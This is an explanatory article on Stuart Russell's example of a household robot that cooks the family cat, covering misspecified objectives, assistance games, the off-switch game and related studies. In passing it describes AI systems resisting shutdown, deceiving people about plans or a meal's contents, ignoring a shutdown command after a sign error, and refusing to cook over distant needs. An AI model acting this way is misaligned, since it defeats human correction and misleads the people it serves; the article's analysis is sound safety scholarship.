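# Stuart Russell's example of the household robot that cooks the family cat

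## The story and how Russell has told it

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the example of a household robot that cooks the family cat to talk about machines that do not know what people care about. He tells it on page 180 of *Human Compatible* (2019), his book for general readers on how people can keep control of machines more intelligent than themselves. In the story, a robot is looking after the children while a parent works late. The children are hungry and the refrigerator is empty. Then the robot notices the cat. It knows the cat's value as food but not its value to the family as a companion, which Russell calls its sentimental value, so it cooks the cat. Within hours the world's media are full of roasted cats, and the industry that makes such robots has collapsed.

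Russell tells the story in only five sentences, but he and other writers have used it to support three separate claims. The first is that a machine can do its job well and still make a terrible choice if its builders left something out of its objective. The second is that a machine unsure of what people want would ask before it touched the cat. The third is that makers of household robots have good reason to be careful, because a single cooked cat would ruin them all. In the book, Russell tells the story to make this third, commercial claim. Journalists who repeat it tend to use it for the other two.

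### Russell and the argument of the book

Russell and Peter Norvig of Google wrote the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. More than 1,300 universities teach from it, according to the biography that accompanies Russell's 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*. The first edition, of 1994, already had a section on what would happen if AI succeeded. Russell says in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) that he included it because people in the field did not seem to be thinking about that very much. In January 2015 he drafted an open letter calling for research to make AI beneficial as well as powerful, and he later founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

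Russell's argument starts from the objective, which in AI means whatever a machine's builders set it to maximise, written as a score for each possible outcome. Games give the clearest examples. His chapter *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* uses backgammon, where every position scores zero until the game ends, and the final position scores between −192 and +192, depending on who wins, how, and for what stake. The machine looks for the moves that lead to the highest score.

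Russell calls this approach the standard model. People supply a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. On page 172 he grants that this worked while machines were stupid and could do little, because anyone who put in the wrong objective had a good chance of switching the machine off, fixing the mistake and trying again. A far more capable machine, he argues, would pursue the wrong objective regardless, resist attempts to switch it off, and perhaps deceive people about its plans until they could no longer interfere. None of this would require malice, since it would all follow from working out the best plan for a bad objective. Russell's usual illustration is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that his food, drink and relatives did too. In the TED talk he uses the term "King Midas problem" for any objective that doesn't match what people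 really want.

Russell proposes replacing the standard model with three principles, which are meant to guide researchers, not to serve as laws for robots. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean far more than taste. He asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing in full detail a life the reader might lead, and then saying which life is better or that they are equally good. A preference is anything that could affect that choice, from a pizza topping to the survival of the species. In earlier talks he used the word "values" and had to keep explaining what he meant. He told the TED audience that he did not mean "touchy-feely, goody-goody values", and on page 178 of the book he says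 he chose "preferences" because "values" made people think he wanted to install his own moral code. In Russell's sense, a family's attachment to its cat is a preference, as is the children's wish for dinner.

On page 174, Russell considers whether machines should serve the preferences of animals too. He answers that people already care about animals, and that it would be hard to defend building machines that give animals more weight than people do. If people come to care more about animals, the machines will adapt. So a robot that followed his principles would spare the cat because the family wants it alive, and would consider the cat's own interest in living only to the extent that people care what happens to cats.

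Russell's argument depends mostly on the second principle, that the machine should be uncertain about its objective. A machine that is certain of its objective has no reason to check whether a plan is acceptable, since it has already calculated that the plan is the best one available. Russell writes that people can jump up and down and scream at it to stop, and it will treat this as noise. A machine that is uncertain can learn from the screaming, so it has a reason to defer to people and let them switch it off.

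When Russell says that machines should learn from behaviour, he means that they should infer what people want, not copy what they do. His example is an official who takes bribes because his salary will not pay for his children's education. A machine that watched this man would learn how much he wants his children to go to university, and would look for honest ways to help. Russell admits that the inference is difficult. People are not perfectly rational, so their choices are imperfect evidence of their preferences, and a machine has to allow for the difference.

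### The tellings, from 2015 onwards

Russell was telling the cat story by March 2015, when Quanta Magazine interviewed him at a physics meeting in San Antonio. The interviewer asked how to deal with differences in people's values. Russell replied that a robot in the home has to share a good part of human values, or it will do stupid things such as putting the cat in the oven because the fridge is empty and the kids are hungry. The owner would see that the machine was "missing some chunk of what's obvious to humans" and would not want it in the house. He then used the same example to argue that robot makers have a large economic incentive to get human values right, because one or two such incidents would make people lose confidence and stop buying the robots.

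This early version combines the incomplete objective with the economic incentive, but the economic half is fairly mild: it takes "one or two" cats, and the damage is lost sales. Russell soon made it stronger. In an undated piece for TIME, *Moral Philosophy Will Become Part of the Tech Industry*, a "lowly" robot does something "silly" with the cat and the whole domestic-robot industry comes to an end. Russell uses the cat there to support one of his two reasons for optimism, that firms will have to solve the problem long before anyone builds a superintelligent machine. His short essay for Edge gives the same reason and ends on nearly the same words about moral philosophy becoming an industry, but it refers to domestic robots and self-driving cars in general instead of the cat. The economic argument evidently doesn't depend on the cat, though it is much less memorable without it.

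Russell contrasts the cat's sentimental and nutritional value in his June 2016 article for Scientific American, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* He gives an early version of the three principles, concedes that people are irrational and inconsistent, and then uses the cat to argue that the plan can still work. He says that one badly designed robot that cooked the cat, without recognising that its sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value, would destroy the industry. Russell used almost the same sentence again in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, after the technical argument, under the heading "Practical Considerations".

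Other people were telling their own versions of the story by then. Ariel Conn's *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (2016), written for the Future of Life Institute, sets it in the late 2020s. The owner, having forgotten to buy meat, asks the robot for a tasty, high-protein dinner and comes home to find that it has cooked the cat. In this version, nobody goes out of business. Conn uses the story as an example of a machine that does not understand human values, then presents Russell's proposed remedy, a robot that learns those values by watching people and interacting with them. In the same article, Russell describes a robot that would have asked Midas "Are you sure?" before granting his wish, but he does not yet connect this idea to the cat story.

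Russell's slides for *Provably Beneficial AI*, a talk he gave at a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017, present the cat story separately from the idea that a robot should ask questions first. One slide describes what he later called an assistance game, a formal model in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing them. One property it lists for the best solutions is that the robot has an incentive to ask questions first. Much later, under "Reasons for optimism," Russell notes that even machines well below human intelligence will need to share human values if they are to work around people, and that the economic incentives for this are strong. The next slide is a mock newspaper headline, "Deranged robot cooks kitty for family dinner."

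Russell repeated the headline at the TED conference that April, where he told the full comic version of the story, with the parent late from work "again" and a pause for laughter when the robot sees the cat. Earlier in the talk, he had used two other stories to show what happens when a machine gets human preferences wrong. In one, a digital assistant delays the UN secretary-general's plane so that its owner can get to an anniversary dinner. In the other, a household robot refuses to cook for its hungry owner because people in South Sudan need help more urgently. Russell then turned to reasons for optimism, and he told the cat story to show that companies have a "huge incentive" to get things right.

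Russell also says the TED robot "hasn't quite learned the human value function properly". The value function is the score that represents what people want. The robot learns preferences but has not finished learning them, so it is closer to the kind of machine Russell recommends than to the standard model. Told this way, the story is a warning about machines that learn badly, and giving up fixed objectives would not be enough to save the cat.

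The robot first asks a human about cooking the cat in Northeastern University's undated report of Russell's lecture there, *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)*. The report shows Russell at a podium in front of the same headline. Its account of the three principles uses the book's word "preferences" where the TED talk had "values", which suggests a date somewhat after April 2017. The reporter writes that Russell wants a robot that sees the empty fridge and the cat and "calls mom to ask if feline is an acceptable menu item". This is the plainest form of the claim about uncertainty, and people who like the story often like it for this reason. The wording is the reporter's, not a quotation from Russell. It fairly describes what he thinks a robot should do, but he doesn't end the story that way in any of his own articles, the TED talk or the book.

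In *Human Compatible* the story appears under the heading "Reasons for Optimism", which begins on page 179. People often ask Russell why he thinks the field could ever abandon the standard model, given the momentum behind it. His first answer is that customers will want machines that defer to them by asking questions, asking permission, trying things out on a small scale and accepting correction. He says systems that fail to do this will have severe consequences, and gives the cat as his example. Although he mentions asking permission a few lines before the story, the conclusion he draws from it is about companies. One careless firm could destroy the business of all the others, so companies have a motive to band together and enforce safety standards.

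Russell's wording also changed. In the 2016 and 2017 articles and the TED talk, the robot fails to see that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. In the book, it does not understand sentimental value at all. Both robots would cook the cat, but the first gives the family's affection too little weight and the second leaves it out entirely, so they would need different repairs.

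The cat is a minor figure in the book. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) says Russell's usual example of life with a superintelligent machine is Robbie, a robot butler, and Harriet, the woman he serves. But John Thornhill put the cat near the top of a *Financial Times* column on the book, which the NZ Herald reprinted. In his version, the robot opens the fridge, works out the cat's nutritional value and serves "a feline fricassee". Thornhill uses the example to illustrate the harm that powerful systems might do through thoughtless misuse. The column's remedy is a machine that checks in with people from time to time. The owner has asked for a meal, as in Conn's version. Russell's own robots mostly have a standing duty to look after the children or see that they eat, so the harm doesn't result from a careless order.

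In 2021 the story reached its most prominent platform, the BBC's Reith Lectures. Russell was the first computer scientist chosen to give them, as the Center for Human-Compatible AI noted in *Stuart Russell* (2021). The BBC's digest of the four lectures, *Nine Things You Should Know About AI*, puts the cat under the heading "AI can harm us", as an example of what goes wrong when a machine has a fixed but imperfect objective. It quotes Russell on the cat's sentimental and nutritional value and stops at "you can imagine what happens next!", leaving out the headline and the ruined industry. Its other examples are social media algorithms that amplify clickbait and an imaginary system that cures the acidity of the oceans with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The digest then turns to humility, and to machines that ask permission before they do something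 people might object to. Because the BBC's editors chose this order, it is better evidence of how the public encountered the story than of what Russell wanted to prove with it.

In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a July 2024 talk to AI safety researchers, Russell (2024) left out the cat and illustrated the danger of fixed objectives with Midas and with a machine that stops climate change by getting rid of people. He then said that the newest systems have a different problem. Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to imitate what people do rather than to optimise a fixed objective that somebody wrote down. Russell thinks the models are likely to pick up human goals in the process and pursue them on their own account. His example was the chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it.

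## Why the robot cooks the cat: a value missing from its objective

The robot can cook the cat even when every part of it works. It can see the kitchen correctly, catch the cat, light the oven and serve a safe and filling meal. The fault is in the score it is trying to raise, as a small example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the robot can only cook the cat or wait for the parent to come home.

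| Action | Score under the robot's objective | Worth to the family |
|---|---|---|
| Cook the cat | 10 | 10 − 1,000 = −990 |
| Wait for the parent | 0 | 0 |

The family and the robot both assign 10 points to feeding the hungry children. The family also loses 1,000 points if a pet it loves dies, but the robot's objective omits this loss. The robot therefore compares 10 points for cooking the cat with 0 for leaving it alone, and cooks the cat. It would do the same if the loss were a million points, because a loss missing from its objective can't affect its choice.

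The objective wouldn't have to be very accurate to save the cat. Any penalty above 10 would be enough, even one that undervalued the cat by a factor of ninety. With a penalty of 5, the robot would still cook the cat, because cooking it would score 5 points and leaving it alone would score 0. The robot in Russell's articles makes this mistake.

Making the robot better at its job makes the outcome worse for the family. The expected value of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If a clumsy robot has a 30% chance of catching the cat, and a failed attempt has a payoff of zero, cooking has an expected value of 3 for the robot and −297 for the family. If the chance rises to 99%, the figures become 9.9 and −980.1. Both robots prefer cooking the cat, but the skilled one prefers it by a wider margin and will almost certainly succeed.

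A better planner might also find more options, which could save the cat by luck. If the robot finds that it can order a pizza, and pizza scores 12, it orders pizza. But if the objective also counts money, and pizza scores only 8 after the bill, the robot cooks the cat.

### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), both then at the Berkeley center that Russell founded, worked out when an omission of this kind is bound to do harm. Their model describes the world by a list of attributes, and a person always prefers more of each. The robot's objective includes only some of them. A constraint limits how much of everything there can be at once, so past some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. The robot keeps changing the world in small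 steps to raise its objective as far as possible.

They first prove that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it a little more and use the resources this frees to raise an attribute that is in the objective, so the process would not have settled. In the cat example, the floor is the cat's death and the freed resource is meat.

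Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this need not be a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. Their main theorem covers the cases where it isn't. It assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad for the person, and that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. For any given level of misery, a low enough floor guarantees that the robot will eventually push the person below that level, whichever attributes the designers picked and however the robot optimises them. Their worked example is a system that recommends online content. People care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. When the system optimises only the first two, the total value rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly. The total also ends up falling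 for every other pair.

The cat story fits the small theorem better than the big one, because the family's loss is limited to one cat and the robot acts once instead of optimising forever. But the assumption that attributes compete does explain why the fridge has to be empty in the story. With food in the fridge, the children's dinner and the cat's life don't compete, so a robot with the same faulty objective feeds the children and leaves the cat alone. It could do this for years, and its makers could test it in many well-stocked kitchens and find nothing wrong.

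Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The robot could hold constant everything that its objective doesn't mention. Any gain on the objective would then be a real gain for the person, and the cat would stay alive. But the robot would have to leave alone a very large set of things that nobody has listed, and they expect this to remain hard to do reliably. Alternatively, people could revise the objective at regular intervals. This provably helps if the robot wastes nothing, if the objective always covers what the person cares about most at that moment, and if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. The cat example fails the last condition because the robot can cook the cat before the parent revises the objective.

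Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also attribute the harm to skill. They study machines that pursue a fixed objective based only on outcomes, and prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable machine will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random or simple behaviour is safe. In their example, a humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there. Limiting a machine's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still leaves the machine useful.

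Cooking one cat falls far short of what Marklund and colleagues mean by catastrophe. They also grant that most known cases of machines exploiting a flawed objective have been harmless, and that designers can typically fix the objective afterwards, as the cat robot's maker would presumably try to do.

### A rule against cooking the cat

The obvious fix, a rule against cooking the cat, deletes only one row of the table. The robot then takes the best remaining action. If the family also keeps a rabbit, that may be cooking the rabbit, at perhaps 8 points against 0 for waiting. The makers can add rabbits to the rule, and then goldfish, but each addition protects only one more kind of animal, and the robot then turns to another source of protein.

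Russell made the general point in his lecture at Northeastern University with the example of a robot asked to cure cancer. It might give everybody tumours to have as many chances as possible to find a treatment. Russell said he can forbid that mistake if he thinks of it in advance, but with machines more intelligent than their makers, "you can't anticipate every possible solution".

This reason doesn't quite apply to the cat, because a household robot is not more intelligent than its makers. The makers fail here because they are writing one list for a great many homes, and people get attached to all sorts of things.

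Broad rules do better than narrow ones. "Kill no animal" covers the cat, the rabbit and the goldfish, and a sensible manufacturer would include something like it. But it would also stop the robot from setting a mousetrap or boiling a lobster, which some owners will want it to do, so the rule would need a list of exceptions. It also wouldn't protect the pumpkin that one of the children has been growing for a school competition. Rules like this are worth having because they prevent the harms that people have thought of, but they give the robot no reason to avoid other harms.

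### Not knowing and not caring

Russell's wording leaves it unclear what the robot lacks. The robot he described at TED lacks knowledge, because it hasn't finished learning what people want. It may be trying to do what the family wants while holding a false belief about what that is. The example also fits an indifferent robot, which may know that the family loves the cat and may predict the tears at dinner, but whose objective gives the tears no weight.

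One way to tell an ignorant robot from an indifferent one would be to ask it beforehand whether the family will be upset. The ignorant robot would say no, while the indifferent robot, if it answered truthfully, would say yes and still cook the cat.

They also need different fixes. The owner can fix the ignorant robot by telling it about the cat, or its makers can let it read what people write about their pets. More facts won't make the indifferent robot spare the cat, and may make it more effective. If it knows that upset children leave food on their plates, it has a reason not to tell them what is in the stew until they have finished.

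### Would an intelligent machine be so foolish?

A natural objection is that a machine clever enough to run a household would not be stupid enough to cook the pet. The ethicist David Leslie (2019) raises it in *Raging robots, hapless humans*, his review of Russell's *Human Compatible* for Nature. He lists the cat-cooking robot with two of Russell's other examples, a machine that gives everyone tumours and one that suffocates humanity while removing acid from the oceans, and struggles to find any intelligence in them. He blames Russell's definition of machines as intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives (p. 9). Leslie objects that this reduces intelligence to instrumental rationality, which is skill at finding the means to whatever ends one has. He adds that Russell all but admits that this skill is not the whole of intelligence.

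Russell's essay for Edge contains a reply, which is that being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions. Even if a machine maximises superbly and has an accurate model of the world, he writes, its decisions may look "ineffably stupid" to an ordinary person if its objective doesn't match what people value. So Russell and Leslie agree that cooking the cat is stupid. They disagree about whether to call a machine intelligent when it does stupid things efficiently, a question of wording that doesn't change the risk to the cat.

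Russell doesn't defend the definition as an ideal, either. On the same page of the book, he says that the field's motto, "the more intelligent the better", is a mistake because of how people have understood intelligence. In the Edge essay, he rejects the excuse that a system's decisions were great and only its objective was wrong. If a person behaved that way, he says, we would call it the person's fault, because we expect people to learn what is desirable as well as how the world works. Leslie concludes that the real problem is to restrain developers who build increasingly autonomous systems on this misguided definition. This conclusion is closer to Russell's position than the tone of Leslie's review suggests.

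In her New York Times essay *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raises a substantive objection to Russell's example of a climate machine that gets rid of people to lower carbon dioxide. Her argument also applies to the robot that cooks the cat. She holds that human intelligence is tightly integrated, so problem-solving can't be separated from emotions, social judgment and common sense. In her view, a generally intelligent machine, if people ever build one, would develop its goals along with its other abilities by living in human society, rather than having an engineer insert them. Its common sense and values would then temper how it pursued those goals.

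Mitchell says she can't prove this. Even if she is right, her argument is about general intelligence, and the robot in *Human Compatible* is a household product from a careless firm, well short of superintelligence. A robot that can plan a meal and handle a knife but has poor social judgment is, in Mitchell's term, a narrow savant, and nothing in her essay rules it out. But this reply also weakens Russell's example, because if the cat robot is a limited machine, its stupidity is no evidence that a superintelligent one would be stupid in the same way, and Leslie is right that it makes a poor picture of superintelligence.

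### What language models change

It is much harder now than when Russell began telling the story to imagine a robot with no information about how people feel about their cats, because developers increasingly use AI models trained on huge amounts of human writing to plan what household robots do. Russell expected this to help. Just before the cat story in the TED talk, he said that machines would read everything people had ever written, most of which is about "human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it". A model trained on all this has learned that people don't eat their pets. Ignorance is therefore no longer a likely reason for a robot that runs on such a model to cook the cat, but the robot could still do so if its objective gave the cat's life no value.

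Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, think broad knowledge largely removes the danger. They had a language model recall 824 works, mostly science fiction, find the moments when a machine makes an important decision, and write good and bad alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions. The test used 51 questions with 264 possible answers, drawn from works such as *The Terminator* and *WALL-E*, and three people judged which answers were desirable. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human verdict 79.4% of the time, and 95.8% of the time when its instructions included a written set of rules, which they call a constitution. The machines in the stories chose what people wanted only 21.2% of the time.

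Sermanet and colleagues draw from this what they call the Paperclip Paradox, named after the thought experiment about a machine that turns the whole world into paperclips. They argue that a machine that misunderstands simple instructions may be powerful in some narrow way but is unlikely to be broadly powerful, because broad ability brings common sense with it. This is close to Mitchell's claim, and they add data to support it.

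The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. The main results include only the 189 answers on which all the human judges agreed, which probably leaves out the hard cases. The model also already knew the stories, and it only had to say whether an action was desirable, not choose one as a household robot would.

Another of their results counts against the paradox more directly. They told the same model to swap its ideas of good and bad, and its agreement with people fell to 23.3%. Random guessing scores about 51%, so the model must have identified the right answers and given the opposite ones. The instruction reversed its verdicts but left its knowledge of people intact. (A constitution of 128 rules brought agreement back to 92.3%, so instructions can protect the verdicts too.) An indifferent robot can still understand people, so a test of understanding can't rule it out.

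*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) comes closer to Russell's example. Its test, RobotValues, consists of 8,707 computer-generated household scenes as a robot would see them, with 59,612 possible actions in total. In one scene, there is water on the hallway floor and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot can mop up the water before somebody slips, or it can comfort her. Han and colleagues designed the scenes so that no action is clearly the right one and each action puts a different value first.

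The researchers tested ten models that roboticists use, which take in both images and text. When the models weren't told which value to put first, their choices tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and to neglect privacy. The researchers then told each model which value to put first. The models picked a suitable action 65.3% to 79.7% of the time when that value matched their default, but only 13.4% to 24.6% of the time when the two conflicted, compared with about 20% for random choice.

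Part of the trouble was that the models didn't always recognise which value an action served. But even when they did, they followed a conflicting instruction about which value to put first only 15.9% to 29.3% of the time. This is the study's most useful result for the cat example, because it separates knowing which action serves a value from giving that value weight.

Every action in the scenes is reasonable, and most of the models are small by current standards, so the results don't show that these models might cook a pet. When Han and colleagues trained one of the models on part of the collection, its success with conflicting instructions rose from about 18% to about 78%. Developers can evidently teach a model to act on a value as well as recognise it, but they have to do so deliberately.

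Far more capable models still do things nobody wanted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several such cases on real websites, all with minimal impact.

General knowledge about people also isn't enough for the robot to decide whether to cook a rabbit. Some families keep rabbits as pets and others raise them for food. The robot can get this fact from a language model, but not which kind of family it is cooking for.

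## How uncertainty about preferences changes the robot's choice

A robot that can't tell whether a rabbit is a pet or food could ask the family, and it could do the same about the cat. Russell wants robots to ask in such cases without anyone having to write a rule about animals. He models this formally as an assistance game.

In an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same score. The score depends on the state of the world, what each of them does, and the person's preferences, written θ (theta). The person knows θ, but the robot has only a prior, the probabilities it gives to the possible values of θ before it sees any evidence. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define both players' aim as maximizing the expected total score over the game. Because the robot shares the person's score, it gains nothing by serving a dinner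 that horrifies the parent, and it often gains by learning more about θ.

### When a question is worth its cost

In the cat example, θ specifies whether the cat is a loved pet or food. If p is the robot's probability that the cat is a loved pet, then with the payoffs used earlier, cooking has an expected value of 10 − 1,000p and waiting has a value of 0. The robot could also phone the parent, losing 1 point for the interruption, and cook only if the parent says yes. It would then gain the 10 points only if the cat is food, so asking has an expected value of 10(1 − p) − 1.

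| p | Cook | Ask | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | Cook |
| 0.0005 | 9.5 | 9.0 | 0 | Cook |
| 0.01 | 0 | 8.9 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.5 | −490 | 4 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.95 | −940 | −0.5 | 0 | Wait |

Asking is better than cooking once p exceeds 1/990, or about a tenth of one per cent. The threshold is this low because an unnecessary question loses 1 point, while a necessary one saves 989. A robot with p = 0 never asks, because it is certain that the parent would say yes and the call would only lose a point.

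When p is above 0.9, the robot does better to wait than to ask, because the owner is too unlikely to say yes to justify the call. So in the version of the story where the robot "calls mom", it still assigns at least a one in ten chance to the cat being acceptable as food, which the owner might reasonably find alarming. A better-informed robot would leave the cat alone and call about another meal, such as pizza.

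The arithmetic also depends on the parent hearing the question and answering it correctly. If there is a 1% chance that a distracted parent says yes to cooking a loved pet, the value of asking at p = 0.5 falls from 4 to −0.95, and waiting becomes the robot's better choice.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) proves a general version of this result. In the paper, a robot is considering an action worth u to a person, but it doesn't know u. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and let the person decide whether to switch it off. A rational person allows the action if u is positive and stops it if u is negative. Deferring to that person is therefore worth E[max(u, 0)], the average of u with every negative value replaced by zero. This can't be less than E[u], the value of acting at once, or less than 0, the value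 of switching off. It is greater than both whenever the robot thinks u could be positive or negative. In the cat example, it equals 10(1 − p), the value of asking before 1 point is subtracted for asking.

On page 198 of *Human Compatible*, Russell gives the example of a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. The robot considers every value from −40 to +60 equally likely, so booking at once has an expected value of 10. If the robot describes the plan and waits, there is a 40% chance that the owner will refuse, for a value of 0, and a 60% chance that she will agree, for an average value of 30. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 18.

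If the robot is certain of u, it gains nothing by deferring, and it loses something if the person sometimes makes mistakes. The robot's reason to defer grows with its uncertainty and shrinks as the person becomes less reliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also studied people who make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. They say, for example, that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't show the child a big red off switch.

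When the person is too unreliable to consult, the robot acts on its own best guess. At p = 0.5 it guesses that cooking the cat would be terrible, so the cat is safe, but at p = 0.0005 it guesses that cooking the cat is a good idea. The cat's safety therefore depends heavily on where p comes from.

### Where the robot's estimate comes from

One source of evidence about people's preferences is their behaviour. In the late 1990s, Russell and two colleagues wanted to make simulated insects move like real ones using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns whatever behaviour earns it the most reward. They didn't know what reward to use. On a walk to the supermarket, Russell noticed how the slope and the uneven paving changed his gait, and realised that they should instead work out the reward from the insects' behaviour, which they already had. He called this inverse reinforcement learning.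 The observer starts by assigning a probability to each possible set of preferences, then revises these probabilities as evidence comes in. For example, if a traveller accepts a window seat without checking whether an aisle seat is free, she probably doesn't care much about aisle seats.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people behave as if nobody were watching. In an assistance game, the person knows that the robot is learning and can teach it, for instance by introducing the cat by name on the robot's first day.

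The written record is another source, and it should give the robot a high p to start with. Russell cautions that the record includes propaganda and fiction, so a machine shouldn't take it all at face value.

The home also contains evidence of people's preferences. On page 181, Russell imagines an alien looking into people's houses while everyone is on holiday. It could learn a good deal from the carpets on the floors and the vases set well away from table edges, because people have arranged their homes roughly as they like them. A food bowl with a name on it is similar evidence. Suppose such a bowl appears in 90% of homes where the cat is a pet and 1% of homes where it is food. A robot that starts at p = 0.001, just low enough to cook the cat, moves to about 0.08 when it sees the bowl, and phones the parent. A robot that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.99 and leaves the cat alone.

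A living cat beside an empty fridge gives the robot evidence that the family doesn't regard the cat as meat, because a family that did would probably have eaten it before the food ran out. The evidence is weaker if the fridge was full that morning.

Rohin Shah and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). The algorithm infers which preferences would have led people to leave the world in its present state. Some preferences leave no trace, because the room would look the same with or without them. The paper also gives a reason to treat waiting as the safe default. People have already arranged the home to suit them, so a robot is more likely to spoil it by acting than by doing nothing.

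The first algorithm had to consider every past that could have produced the present, which is feasible only in very small simulated worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) instead trained models to run events backwards. Their program could reproduce a particular skill in a physics simulator after seeing a single state from a skilled performance, which is a much easier problem than working out a family's attachments from its kitchen.

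### Preferences that the prior leaves out

If the probability p starts at exactly zero, evidence such as a bowl, a collar or a screaming child can't change it, because updating multiplies p and any multiple of zero is zero. Russell discusses this problem on page 201. Suppose a robot is certain that its owner values a paperclip at between 25 and 75 cents, but the true figure is 12. The robot will become increasingly confident that the answer is 25. As it approaches certainty, it will stop asking permission, much like a machine with a fixed objective.

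In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows how a programming error can have the same effect. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games.) In one of Carey's games, a risky action is worth either 2 points or −50 to a person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the robot's scoring formula contains a sign error, so that it counts the −50 as +54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the person says. The person therefore loses 50 points in 5% of games. This is an average loss of 2.5 points per game, more than the person can gain from the other games.

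The equivalent in the kitchen would be a robot that adds 1,000 points for cooking a loved pet instead of subtracting them. When the parent shouts that everyone loves the cat, the robot becomes more inclined to cook it.

Giving the person a shutdown command doesn't help in Carey's game, because the faulty robot calculates that obeying would lose points. If the programmers hard-wire obedience, the person can again expect a net gain, unless the robot finds a way to avoid situations where the command works. These results are consistent with the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs about the person are sound, but Carey objects that people need an off switch most when something like this has gone wrong.

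Russell responds that the robot should never give zero probability to a logically possible preference. It should also allow for preferences nobody has listed, and suspect one when a person's choices otherwise make no sense. In 2019 he knew of no working robot of this kind. Rohin Shah, who reviewed the book and Carey's paper in his Alignment Newsletter, thinks such a prior could work in principle, but that in practice the computation may be too large and people's preferences change. He also argues that objections like Carey's are worrying only if designers can't write even a reasonable prior, which he considers a strong claim.

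Shah's reply is convincing in the case of the cat, because any prior based on human writing will include affection for pets. Such a prior also gives the robot some chance of suspecting that a child's pumpkin matters to somebody. But a broad prior doesn't correct a sign error, so Carey's argument for an off switch that works regardless of the robot's beliefs still holds.

### People who don't do what they want

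Another objection is that a robot can learn nothing about people's preferences from their behaviour unless it assumes something about how they are irrational. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) attributes this result to Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. Suppose the parent fills the cat's bowl every morning. The parent may want a healthy cat and act sensibly, or may want the cat to starve and reliably do the opposite of what would achieve this. Both explanations predict a full bowl, so watching for more mornings won't show the robot which is right.

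People dismiss the second explanation because they already know roughly how human minds work. A robot needs similar assumptions, and it can't get them from the behaviour it is trying to explain. Russell accepts this (pp. 232–235). When the Go champion Lee Sedol played a losing move against a computer, he wasn't showing a wish to lose. Russell notes that people can use their own minds as a model of other people's, which machines can't do, so he wants psychologists and neuroscientists to help. Shah thinks a full model of how preferences produce behaviour would be extremely hard to get right. He finds it plausible that people could correct the mistakes as they appeared, but isn't sure this would be enough.

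The robot doesn't need a full model of human preferences to spare the cat. If the parent shouts "one more scratch and you're stew", the robot has to recognise anger and not treat the threat as an instruction to cook. Even a crude understanding of people should keep p above 1/990, and the robot can then ask. Weaker or hidden attachments would be harder to infer.

### Too many questions

A robot that phoned its owner about every small decision would be useless, so Russell counts the use of her time as a loss. If asking a question subtracts c points in the cat example, asking is the best choice only when p lies between c/990 and 1 − c/10. When c is 5, that range is about 0.5% to 50%. When c is above 9.9, asking is never the best choice. Russell adds that an owner who is grumpy about interruptions shouldn't be surprised if the robot sometimes does things she doesn't like.

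*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies similar reasoning to robots that use language models to interpret instructions. It determines whether the robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. Derner sets the penalties in advance: 20 points for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, 2 for asking about an unsafe one and 1 for asking about a clear one. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot acts when it is more than about 95% sure that the instruction is clear. It refuses when the chance that the instruction is unsafe exceeds 60%, and asks in between.

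Derner fitted the system on 432 household instructions and tested it with three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. On 441 new household instructions, it averaged 0.28 penalty points per instruction for mistakes and questions, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler ways of using the same models. It carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions across the household test and two other robot settings. But when the models were just prompted to execute, ask or refuse, they carried out an unsafe instruction in only one of 852 attempts, so the lower penalty came mostly from something other than blocking unsafe instructions.

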